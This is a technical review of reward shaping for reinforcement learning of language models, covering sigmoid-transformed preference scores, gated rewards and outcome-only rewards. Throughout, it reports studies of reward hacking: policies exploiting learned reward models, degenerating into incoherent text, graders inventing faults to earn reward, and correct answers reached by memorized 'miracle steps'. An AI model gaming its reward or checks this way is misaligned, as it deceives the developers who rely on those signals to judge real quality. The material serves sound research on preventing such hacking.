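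A centre that is too high is worse under the pure product. At b = 20 the same four scores all map to less than 0.0002, but the lower tail of the sigmoid is nearly exponential, so each value is about 2.7 times the one before and the outlier problem returns. In a group with four wrong answers, the correct rollouts with scores of 8 and 9 fall below the mean and get negative advantages. The weighted product avoids the worst of this because it gives every correct answer a reward of at least 1 − λ.

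Real scores can be this far from zero. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) applied a widely used mathematics reward model to 750 solutions of problems whose answers are hard to check by program. Of the correct solutions, 62.4% scored 7 or higher, where a sigmoid with a = 1 and b = 0 exceeds 0.999. Scores also drift during training. When Tao and colleagues trained a policy on this model's scores alone, using hard-to-check problems, the average score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on a standard test fell to almost zero. A sigmoid centre chosen at the start of that run would soon have been far too low.

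### Preference as Reward

The best centre can differ from prompt to prompt, because the arbitrary constant in a preference score can differ too. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, therefore centre each score on the score of another response to the same prompt. Their method, Preference as Reward, samples this reference response from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The reward is

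q = σ(s − s_ref)

The reward is the sigmoid of the policy response's score minus the reference's score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response to the reference, as implied by the reward model's scores. Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the reward. A response that ties with the reference gets a reward of 0.5, and one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88. With several references, the reward is the average of these probabilities, though one reference worked about as well as ten.

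Fu and colleagues tested the method on general chat prompts, which have no verifier, so the learned score is the whole reward. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, for one pass through the data with Proximal Policy Optimization. DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's, adjusting for length, and also graded the trained model from 0 to 10 on a second benchmark.

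| Reward | Win rate against the starting model | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Score standardized by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score scaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
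| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score made the model's output incoherent. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one policy trained this way produced a meaningless string of technical and celestial vocabulary. Clipping the score also failed, probably because the limits followed the running mean and so rose with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling of 5 reduced the damage in a separate run. Over a second pass through the data, performance declined with min-max scaling but held steady with Preference as Reward, which subtracts a reference score before applying the sigmoid. A sigmoid without that subtraction did substantially worse.

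These gains depend partly on the training algorithm. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to a more stable value network, which predicts reward in Proximal Policy Optimization. GRPO has no value network, and the benefit there was smaller. In GRPO runs on another chat dataset, Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw score and ended near 0.62 with Preference as Reward. Qwen3-4B ended slightly higher with the raw score, at 0.84 compared with 0.81.

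The probabilities also followed the judged win rate only up to about 0.8, and beyond that a higher value was a poor guide to better answers. The sigmoid helps because it flattens at high scores, so the policy gets little extra reward for pushing them further up.

### Why a sum of log-sigmoids acts like a logical AND

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had earlier taken the logarithm of the same probability as the reward:

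u = log σ(s − s_ref)

They call a response good if a judge would prefer it to the reference, and they want the trained model to behave like the starting model restricted to good responses. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying the starting model's probability for each response by the chance that the response is good. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model multiplies the same probability, at the optimum, by e^(u/γ), where *u* is the reward and γ is the weight of the penalty. With γ = 1, the two factors match if *u* is the logarithm of the chance that the response is good. Other values of γ make the preference for good responses stronger or weaker.

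The logarithm reduces the reward for making a good response slightly better. Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With γ = 1, training on raw scores favors the second by a factor of ten relative to the starting model, while training on log-sigmoids favors it by about 1%.

For two properties with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the transformed rewards add up to

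log q₁ + log q₂ = log(q₁q₂)

If the two judgments are independent for a given response, q₁q₂ is the probability that the response is good in both respects, and maximizing log q₁ + log q₂ maximizes that probability. Adding raw scores doesn't, because a centred raw score is the logarithm of the odds, and adding logarithms multiplies the odds. For example, a response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 has the same raw sum as one with 0.45 and 0.99, since the odds multiply to 9 × 9 = 81 for the first and 0.82 × 99 ≈ 81 for the second. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, which favor the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

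In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, summing the log-sigmoids of the scores made responses both more helpful and more harmless than a weighted sum of raw scores did. Centring the scores, which means subtracting a reference score, made no difference on its own, and the log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw score. For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. The reward saturates early if the reference is too low, but if it is too high, the scores stay on the nearly straight part of the curve, where the transformation has almost no effect.

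Fu and colleagues got a weaker result with the log-sigmoid, which prevented a collapse but left the win rate just below that of the starting model. The two studies used different models and data. The log-sigmoid also has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit, so a response 10 points below its reference earns about −10. Such large negative rewards may have hurt the value network.

### What carries over to a gated reward

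Both studies trained on human preferences in conversation, and Fu and colleagues leave reasoning tasks to future work, so their win rates are not evidence that a sigmoid improves accuracy in mathematics or code. The argument for centring still applies to these tasks, because any score learned from preference pairs includes an arbitrary additive constant. For a gated reward, a correct solution from the starting model could serve as the reference, though there may be none for the hardest problems.

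The log-sigmoid can't be used directly in a gate because it is never positive, so multiplying it by correctness would rank every correct answer below the wrong ones. The pure product *cq* still works as a logical AND. Once the verifier has run, *c* is known to be 0 or 1, so *cq* is the probability that the answer is correct and its reasoning beats the reference. This holds without the independence assumption. *SAIL-RL* (2025), a method for models that reason about images, multiplies scores for the answer, the reasoning and the decision whether to reason, and describes the product as an AND gate. The product is zero for a lucky guess on a complex problem.

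This interpretation requires *q* to be a real preference probability, which in the Bradley-Terry model means a slope of exactly 1. Lowering the slope to avoid saturation spreads the scores out better but makes the interpretation invalid. Even with a slope of 1, the weighted product is only a relaxed AND, because a correct answer with the worst reasoning still receives a reward of 1 − λ.

### Clipping, scaling and bounded grades

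Other transformations treat the four correct scores from the earlier example differently. The values are GRPO's advantages after each transformation.

| Transformation | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.75 | −0.57 | −0.40 | 1.72 |
| Min-max scaling within the group | −0.75 | −0.57 | −0.40 | 1.72 |
| Clipping at 5 | −1.18 | −0.51 | 0.17 | 1.52 |
| Sigmoid with a = 1, b = 2.5 | −1.19 | −0.55 | 0.25 | 1.49 |
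| Ranks | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

Clipping with well-chosen limits does nearly the same job as a well-centred sigmoid, but it gives all scores beyond a limit the same value, while a sigmoid still separates them slightly.

Min-max scaling maps the lowest score in the group to 0 and the highest to 1. In an all-correct group it changes nothing, because it only shifts and stretches the scores, and GRPO's standardization undoes both. It does matter in mixed groups, where Tao and colleagues scale the correct and wrong rollouts separately. Their tightest setting puts correct answers between 0.95 and 1.05 and wrong ones between −0.05 and 0.05. This fixes the sign problem and keeps every correct answer above every wrong one. However, the best correct rollout gets 1.05 and the worst 0.95 whether their raw scores differ by 0.01 or by 12. An outlier also still pushes the other scores close together.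 If four correct rollouts score 1, 2, 3 and 15, the first three become 0.950, 0.957 and 0.964. The tightest range worked best on problems with easily checked answers, while wider ranges helped when the training data included problems that the verifier often marked wrongly.

Replacing scores with their ranks removes outliers completely, but it treats trivial and large differences between scores alike. In *HumorGen* (2026), which trains models to write jokes, clipping the top two scores left the advantages as skewed as before, and only ranking centred them.

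Rubric grades already lie between 0 and 1, so they don't need a sigmoid. Adding one with a = 1 and b = 0 would turn grades of 0, 0.5 and 1 into 0.50, 0.62 and 0.73, so fatally flawed reasoning would earn more than two-thirds as much as fully correct reasoning. A sigmoid applied to a bounded input needs a steep slope and a centre inside the input's range. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a sigmoid to rank finished solutions to problems with images. The sigmoid takes a reliability estimate between 0 and 1 and reduces the scores of steps that depend on the image when the solution seems to have misread the image.

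Bounded grades can still carry little information. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rate solutions from 0 to 10 and found that at one stage its ratings clustered around 5. They changed the training setup to counter this, because rescaling can't separate solutions that received the same rating.

### Errors and small differences that remain

A sigmoid always rises with the raw score, so it preserves the scorer's ranking, including its mistakes. If the reward model scores a polished but unsound derivation above a terse and valid one, *q* will also be higher for the unsound one. Tao and colleagues measured how often their reward model scored a correct rollout above a wrong one in the same group. The median was 92%, but in 13.7% of groups the model did about as well as chance. Applying a sigmoid wouldn't change these figures. A gate makes it harmless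 to score a wrong rollout above a correct one, since the verifier separates the two. The reward model still has to distinguish sound from unsound reasoning among correct answers, an ability the test didn't measure.

Dividing by a group's standard deviation can magnify the small differences that remain after the sigmoid. With b = 0, the sigmoid maps the saturated scores of 8, 9, 10 and 11 to values that differ by at most 0.0003. If these are the scores of a group's four rollouts and all four are correct, the resulting advantages are −1.65, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. Saturation therefore distorts the differences in all-correct groups, whereas it erases them in groups that also contain incorrect rollouts. In all-correct groups, the differences disappear only when rounding makes the values equal, which happens at raw scores above about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic.

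*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) quantifies this for a recommender system. With rewards of 0 or 1 and groups of eight, the standard deviation of a group containing both rewards is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of groups by a factor of at most 1.51. With a reward averaged over 40 people's choices, the division can give one person's choice the same weight as a unanimous one. One training run with the averaged reward diverged, but another, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the same effect in image generation an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking to it, because training optimizes the policy for differences that are mostly noise.

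A possible remedy is a dead zone, which sets small deviations to zero. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use one for programming agents in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*. The policy compares pairs of its own attempts that had the same test result, and the method turns the comparisons into standardized scores. It sets scores within half a standard deviation of the mean to zero and compresses the rest with the hyperbolic tangent, a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1. The main experiment adjusted only the rewards of failed attempts. Accuracy was 32.0% without the dead zone or the compression, 32.6% with the dead zone alone and 33.2% with both. The last figure varied by 1.4 points between evaluation runs, so the ordering could be due to chance.

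Wu and colleagues standardize the scores before applying the dead zone, so it can't filter out a group whose scores are all nearly equal. With two attempts, the standardized scores are always ±0.71, which is outside the dead zone, however close the original scores were. To ignore such a group, the method would have to apply the threshold before standardizing.

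## The case for rewarding the final answer alone

Rescaling a quality score can't correct its mistakes, and the simplest way to keep those mistakes out of training is not to use the score. Supporters of this view argue that a verifier, unlike a learned score, is hard to fool. They add that the score may be unnecessary. If sound reasoning reaches correct answers more often than unsound reasoning, rewarding correct answers will favor sound reasoning without measuring it.

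### DeepSeek's reasons

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with rewards from fixed rules alone. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for enclosing the reasoning in tags. They used no neural reward model to score either outcomes or steps on reasoning tasks because, in their experience, policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model also takes a lot of computation and complicates the process.

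DeepSeek's judge at the time made many errors that a model in training could exploit. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company's main model scored 84.3% on the reasoning part of a benchmark for judges, and 89.2% when it took a majority vote over six attempts.

Guo and colleagues did not judge the reasoning at all, partly because they suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would limit what the model explored. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

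They did use learned rewards for general requests, where no verifier exists. But they limited these rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Their objection is therefore partly to how long a model trains on a learned score, which may work for a few hundred steps but fail over thousands.

DeepSeek has since changed course, but mainly for tasks without an answer that a program can check. Ten months after DeepSeek-R1, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) called the final answer an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning. Four of the paper's nine authors had been core contributors to DeepSeek-R1. The team wanted a model that writes proofs, which often have no final answer to check, so they trained a language model to grade each proof 0, 0.5 or 1 and used the grade as a reward.

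During training, this grader could earn full reward by predicting the right grade while inventing faults in the proof. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported faults were real. The second grader's average rating of the criticism's quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed equally accurate. As the policy produced harder proofs, the researchers labeled them and retrained the first grader, extra work that Guo and colleagues had wanted to avoid. In the last two rounds, repeated automatic checks replaced human labels entirely.

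The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Those results also relied on generating and refining many proofs per problem, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward. They show that training against a learned grader can produce strong results when developers keep improving the grader, but not that a learned score adds anything when a verifier is available.

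DeepSeek still treats tasks differently depending on how easy they are to check. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes simple verifiers and test cases as effective for easily checked tasks. For the others, the developers use the policy itself as a judge that follows written rubrics, and they train it to grade and to solve problems at the same time.

### Why sound reasoning should win

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the mathematical argument for leaving the reasoning unscored. They assume that a correct answer is more likely after correct reasoning (probability α) than after incorrect reasoning (probability β), because models have learned strong logical habits from their initial training on text.

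Let *w* be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning. The average outcome reward is then

mean = wα + (1 − w)β

In a large mixed group, the expected advantage of a rollout with correct reasoning is

(α − mean) / std = (1 − w)(α − β) / std

and the expected advantage of a rollout with incorrect reasoning is

(β − mean) / std = −w(α − β) / std

The expected advantage is positive for correct reasoning and negative for incorrect reasoning whenever α > β. On average, GRPO therefore reinforces correct reasoning, even though the verifier checks only the final answer. For example, if 30% of rollouts contain correct reasoning, and 90% of these (α = 0.9) but only 20% of the others (β = 0.2) reach the right answer, the mean reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The expected advantage is then +1.00 for correct reasoning and −0.43 for incorrect reasoning.

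The same algebra applies to any trait that makes a correct answer more likely. Wen and colleagues use it to explain why responses grow longer during training. If long reasoning succeeds more often than short reasoning, training favors longer responses, including on easy problems that don't need them.

### Counting only answers with correct reasoning

To test the argument, Wen and colleagues had to address an apparent counterexample involving pass@K, a common measure of the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. Training on the outcome reward raises pass@K for a single sample, but with many samples the model without this training often catches up. Some researchers concluded that the training only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

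Wen and colleagues suspected that the untrained model was reaching many of its correct answers through faulty reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if both its answer and its reasoning, or chain of thought, are correct. Suppose four of eight samples have the right answer, but only one of those four has sound reasoning. Two samples drawn at random from the eight have a 79% chance of including at least one right answer, but a 25% chance of including the one with sound reasoning.

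Researchers compared a model with 32 billion parameters before and after training on the outcome reward. A smaller language model judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model scored higher than the original on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the original model's data had been collected. The benefit was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a set with many physics problems.

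A learned judge is safer as an evaluator than as a reward, because the policy was never trained against it. Its errors can still affect the comparison, and most of the evidence comes from one pair of models.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves, and the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps onward. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained faulty reasoning. Under the formula, the expected advantages shrink toward zero as β approaches α. They are zero in groups where every answer is correct, which Tan and colleagues saw become more common during training. The outcome reward can thus stop correcting the reasoning on a question before the reasoning is sound.

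### Small gains from rewarding steps

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VERIFY-RL*, tested whether rewarding steps adds much to rewarding answers. They trained small models to differentiate functions, starting with simple expressions and moving on to nested ones. The basic reward was 1 for a correct derivative, which algebra software checked, plus 0.1 for the right format. An extended version added three bonuses:

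- 0.2 for identifying the right rule of calculus
- 0.3 for using the solution of a simpler subproblem
- 0.1 for each correct intermediate step

A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 79.6% accuracy with all three bonuses and 78.6% with the basic reward. Ordering the problems from easy to hard, rather than randomly, added 9.4 points.

The test set had only 100 problems, so one percentage point is one problem. It is also unclear which reward produced the paper's main result of 79.6%, because the text names the basic reward but the ablation table lists the extended one as the default.

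Even if the small gain is accurate, it is weak evidence about learned scores, because fixed rules awarded the bonuses. Differentiation probably also favors the outcome reward. A wrong step in a nested derivative rarely leads to the right answer, so the gap between α and β should be large.

### Correct answers from unsound reasoning

The miracle steps that Mang and colleagues identified, in which a model jumps to the right answer, cast doubt on the claim that a verifier is hard to fool. The researchers suspect memorization. Easy problems and lucky guesses seemed to them unlikely to be the main cause, since the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems on its first try and the range of possible answers was large.

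Training can favor such shortcuts over correct reasoning even if Wen and colleagues' assumption holds. In the example above, 20% of the rollouts with incorrect reasoning reached the right answer. Suppose that one in ten rollouts with incorrect reasoning jumps to a remembered answer, which is correct 95% of the time, and that the rest succeed about 12% of the time. The average is still about 20%, so α is still far above β. But the jump has an expected advantage of (0.95 − 0.41)/0.49 = +1.10, which is higher than the +1.00 for correct reasoning. Training then discourages incorrect reasoning overall but reinforces the kind that most reliably finds the answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training could reinforce a model's biases when these happen to produce correct answers.

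Mang and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with a learned score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from Google, wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem and graded sample solutions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to predict those grades and used its score as the only reward for a policy of the same size. The table compares this policy with one trained on the outcome reward. The first two rows give the chance of at least one success in 1,024 samples on AIME 2024, and the others count faults in solutions with correct answers.

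| Measure | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Correct answer with sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The result in the last row got worse, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer derivations with more room for small errors. Gemini both supplied the rubrics and judged whether the solutions were sound, so the policy may have learned to satisfy Gemini's particular standards. However, human checks found no bias toward the rubric-trained model, and the first row doesn't depend on Gemini's judgment of the reasoning.

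These results also weaken the claim that learned scores are too easy to fool. Of the solutions the judge gave full marks, 17.6% had unsound reasoning, but training on its scores still improved both the answers and the reasoning.

However, the policy trained for only 200 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so the experiment doesn't resolve Guo and colleagues' concern about large-scale training. The judge also stayed fixed, and Mang and colleagues warn that it might undervalue new but valid reasoning as the policy improves. They also can't separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of Gemini's knowledge. Because the score replaced the verifier, the experiment doesn't show what the two would achieve together.

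### When a correct step does not pay

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, examine the remaining claim, that sound reasoning wins because it is right more often. In their simplified model, a policy solves a problem by choosing one operation at each step, and the verifier checks only the final result. Training uses only the rollouts that pass. Whether it reinforces an operation depends on the task-advantage ratio:

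ratio = P(pass, given that the policy chooses the operation) / P(pass, given that it doesn't)

Training makes an operation more likely if its ratio is above 1 and less likely if its ratio is below 1. The policy learns the correct solution if, at every step, the correct operation's ratio exceeds 1 by some fixed margin and every other operation's ratio is below 1. The number of updates needed grows with the square of the number of steps. This supports using the outcome reward on many ordinary problems. For instance, if every wrong step halves the chance of passing, each correct step has a ratio of at least 2, however long the solution is.

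The margin can also be tiny. Suppose the task is to multiply a hidden selection of numbers from a list of 1s and −1s, and the policy must decide whether to include each number. Any wrong selection still gives the right result half the time, and a single correct decision helps only if all the others are correct too. For an untrained policy that chooses at random from a list of *d* numbers, the margin is 1/2^(d−1), or about one in 524,000 when *d* is 20. Barzilai and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in typical reasoning problems, where partly correct work usually helps.

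Their other example shows that a weak starting model can learn the wrong solution. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the policy writes two more digits, each of them 1 or 2. Writing 1 twice always passes. Writing 2 twice passes only if the prompt is 1, and mixed digits never pass. Let p₀ be the initial chance of writing 1 at each step. A first digit of 1 leads to a pass with probability p₀, because the second digit must also be 1. A first digit of 2 leads to a pass with probability (1 − p₀)/2. The correct choice has the advantage only if

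p₀ > (1 − p₀)/2, or p₀ > 1/3

| Initial chance of writing 1 | Pass rate if the first digit is 1 | Pass rate if the first digit is 2 | Pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 30% | 100% |

At p₀ = 0.3, the fully correct solution always passes, while all other solutions together pass only 27% of the time. Wen and colleagues' assumption therefore holds for complete solutions, but training still moves the policy toward a wrong solution. The correct first step rarely leads to a reward because the policy usually follows it with a wrong second step.

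This failure depends on the simplifying assumption that the policy chooses its second digit without regard to the first. A language model takes into account what it has already written, so it could learn to follow a 1 with another 1, which would raise the value of starting correctly. Barzilai and colleagues leave open how to measure the task-advantage ratio in real language models, so it isn't known how often a correct step puts a model at a disadvantage.

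## The case for scoring reasoning only when the answer is correct

Supporters of a hard gate agree that the verifier should decide which answers succeed, but they don't want every success to earn the same reward. They would reward reasoning only when the answer is correct, and use the quality score to rank the correct answers. In StructReward, Li and colleagues treat steps that match a reference solution as auxiliary evidence, which counts only if the answer is correct. In ReCode, Fan and colleagues call correctness a hard constraint that stops the policy from giving up working code for a higher quality score.

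Supporters of this approach accept that a careful plan gets no reward if the resulting program lacks an import statement, because they consider scores for the reasoning behind wrong answers noisy and easy to exploit.

### When reasoning and answer come apart

Part of the case rests on how the outcome reward affects reasoning when used alone. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. A judge model then checked whether each response's reasoning led to its answer. In one response the reasoning arrived at −11, but the final answer was 10 and earned full reward.

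Training on the outcome reward raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of responses that were both correct and consistent with their own reasoning only rose from 47.3% to 47.4%. Nearly the whole gain came from correct answers that the reasoning didn't support. In text-only mathematics, by contrast, Wen and colleagues found that correct reasoning became more common from the first steps of training. The two studies measured different things, since reasoning can be consistent with its answer and still be unsound.

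Jia and colleagues respond with a reward based on ranking only the correct rollouts in each group. A judge sorts these rollouts into tiers, and each one's score is the share of the other correct rollouts it outranks, with ties counting as half. Its reward is this score minus the average score, plus 1. If one of four correct rollouts is best, two tie and one is worst, their rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong rollouts get 0. Accuracy rose to 55.9%, and accuracy with consistent reasoning rose to 54.7%.

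When the judge scored each rollout separately, the figures were only 53.8% and 52.3%. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the side-by-side comparison. But according to their formulas, they also added the separate scores to wrong answers, with a weight of 1. A wrong answer with a perfect reasoning score would then get the same reward as a correct answer with a reasoning score of zero. Only the ranking version had a gate, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit came from comparing rollouts and how much came from gating.

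### A scorer trained on improved and degraded reasoning

ReCode applies the gate to programming. It scores reasoning with the reward model trained on improved and degraded versions of the same reasoning. A coding model with 32 billion parameters wrote the original reasoning and both versions for problems from a collection of 24,000. A degraded version might misstate a constraint, omit a key step, include something irrelevant or stop before the conclusion.

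Fan and colleagues also trained a scorer on numerical grades from the same coding model. It picked the better reasoning in 57.7% of their 219 hand-checked pairs, compared with 62.6% for the scorer trained on rewrites.

A score of 62.6% means the scorer chose correctly in 137 of 219 pairs, where guessing would give about 110. The difference is too large to be luck, but the scorer still gets more than one pair in three wrong. When Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, wrote the reasoning for half of the training problems, accuracy fell to 55.3%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Fan and colleagues suggest that mixed sources dilute the training signal. The coding model that wrote the original training data also wrote the reasoning in the 219 test pairs, so the drop could also mean that the scorer relies partly on that model's writing style.

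The reward for a rollout has three terms:

R = F + c + 1[c = 1] × q

*F* is 1 if the response has the required format, *c* is 1 if the program passes every test, and *q* is the quality score, between 0 and 1. The bracket equals 1 when the program is correct and 0 otherwise, so this is the gated bonus with a weight of 1, plus a format reward.

### Results in code and mathematics

Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model for 1,600 steps. In a second experiment, they used a mathematics model of the same size and kept the scorer they had trained on programming problems. The comparison runs used GRPO with only the format and outcome rewards.

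| Training | Code, average of nine scores | Mathematics, average of three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4 | 24.5 |
| GRPO with format and outcome rewards | 54.9 | 48.0 |
| ReCode | 58.5 | 51.5 |

ReCode scored at least as high as GRPO on all twelve measures, and its responses were 23.4% shorter on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. In one example, the task was to write a program that tests whether a number is a perfect square. The policy trained without a quality score did not account for negative numbers and failed the stricter tests, while the one trained with ReCode addressed negative numbers at the start of its reasoning.

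Some of the gains come from very few problems. The largest gain in code was on the easy part of LiveCodeBench, where the score rose from 58.5% to 68.3%. Those percentages fit a set of 41 problems, so the gain is four problems. In mathematics, the MATH500 score didn't change, and the AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 33.3%, which is two problems out of 30. Those two problems account for more than half of the rise in the average.

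Fan and colleagues didn't test whether random scores would produce the same gain by giving all-correct groups something to learn from. They did try a general-purpose reward model with the same gate, and it helped less over the first 500 steps. That model had picked the better reasoning in 61.6% of the test pairs, only about two pairs fewer than their own model. The source of the scores therefore seems to matter, but accuracy on this test is a poor guide to how useful a scorer will be in training. The test pairs aren't restricted to correct programs, which are the only ones a gated scorer has to rank.

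They also report that the hard gate did better than direct addition or a gate that opens with the share of tests passed.

### How closely good reasoning tracks correct code

ReCode starts from the premise that rigorous reasoning helps produce correct code. To check this, Fan and colleagues generated 44,000 solutions and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge the reasoning. They discarded solutions whose code didn't follow the stated plan. Among the rest, 27.2% of solutions with flawless reasoning passed their tests (3,133 of 11,509), compared with 23.3% of those with flawed reasoning (5,051 of 21,637).

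With so many solutions, a gap of 3.9 points is almost certainly real, but it is small. Wen and colleagues' formula predicts how strongly the outcome reward favors correct reasoning. Applied to this gap, with all the solutions treated as one large group, it gives an expected advantage of +0.06 for flawless reasoning and −0.03 for flawed reasoning, compared with +1.00 and −0.43 in the earlier example.

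This supports scoring reasoning separately, because the outcome reward barely distinguishes the two kinds of reasoning here. It also makes it less likely that better reasoning will produce much better code. Both conclusions depend on the judge, which agreed with human reviewers on 91 of 100 sampled cases. Its errors would make the gap look somewhat smaller than it is. Mixing easy and hard problems could also distort the gap in either direction.

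### Human searches as the standard

A quality score needs a standard of good work. ReCode takes this standard from a language model's rewrites, and *HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) takes it from a person. *HaPRL* trains models to find small details in high-resolution images by repeatedly choosing a region, zooming in and deciding where to look next.

One annotator answered 1,104 such questions in a browser that recorded mouse movements, pauses and zooms. This took about 28 hours. The researchers condensed each recording into a short text that lists the inspected regions in order and what each one revealed, including dead ends. The policy never sees this trace. A judge, a vision-language model with 30 billion parameters, reads it alongside the policy's own search and gives five scores between 0 and 1:

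- whether the search follows what the question asks about
- whether the views obtained support the answer
- whether each step adds information
- whether the zooms are valid and sensibly sized
- whether the written reasoning is concise and tied to visible evidence

The quality score is a weighted average of these scores, with weights that depend on the type of question. For example, supporting evidence counts for 40% when the task is to read text and 30% in a general search. The reward is the pure product *cq*, so wrong answers earn 0.

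The main experiments used Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model from Alibaba. It couldn't use the zoom tool reliably, so Chen and colleagues first trained it on example searches. The last three columns below are percentages. Search quality is the judge's score for searches that ended in a correct answer.

| Training | Accuracy, average of six benchmarks | Search quality, average | Accuracy, hardest benchmark | Search quality, hardest benchmark |
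|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no zooming | 40.07 | – | 13.21 | – |
| Example searches only | 31.36 | 81.99 | 6.60 | 71.54 |
| Then the outcome reward | 33.98 | 82.08 | 8.49 | 65.56 |
| Or then HaPRL | 44.26 | 84.77 | 20.75 | 75.28 |

HaPRL also beat the outcome reward on three other models, by 2.5 to 6.3 points. Tan and colleagues used a multiplicative reward of this kind and got the opposite result for accuracy.

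On the hardest benchmark, training on the outcome reward raised accuracy and lowered search quality. Chen and colleagues conclude that an outcome reward makes search worse. But the accuracy figures are consistent with a test set of 106 questions, so the two search-quality averages cover only seven and nine correct answers. Averaged over all six benchmarks, search quality did not change under the outcome reward. Search quality improved more under HaPRL, but HaPRL trains the policy to raise that score.

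### What the gate did not prevent

Most of HaPRL's advantage depends on the human traces. When the judge used the same five criteria without a trace, average accuracy was 36.41, only 2.43 points above the outcome reward. When the judge instead used a search path written by a strong model that had been given the answer, average accuracy was 39.85. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a path leads straight to the target, so it doesn't show the judge which detours are reasonable.

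They also shuffled the traces, so that the judge compared each search with a trace for a different question. Accuracy fell to 28.63, below both the accuracy from training with the outcome reward alone and the model's starting point of 31.36. The gate still gave wrong answers no reward, so a bad ranking of the correct answers was enough to make the policy worse.

HaPRL's advantage also depends on the starting point. Training on example searches had lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score by almost nine points. A gentler version of that training barely lowered it. From there, the outcome reward reached 43.15 and HaPRL reached 49.02, so the advantage shrank from 10.28 points to 5.87.

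HaPRL checks correctness with a 30-billion-parameter judge model that compares the policy's answer with the reference and accepts paraphrases, so the gate can let a wrong answer through. The same judge marked answers under both rewards and in all the evaluations. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a wrong answer that the judge accepts in training would also be accepted in evaluation. The argument that a verifier is hard to exploit therefore applies less well to this kind of gate.

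### Better returns from later training

Chen and colleagues also tested whether quality scores help later training that doesn't use them. They trained one policy with HaPRL and another with the outcome reward on the same 400 questions, then trained both on another 600 questions with the outcome reward alone. The second stage added 6.13 points for the HaPRL policy (from 36.63 to 42.76) and 0.91 points for the other (from 32.63 to 33.54).

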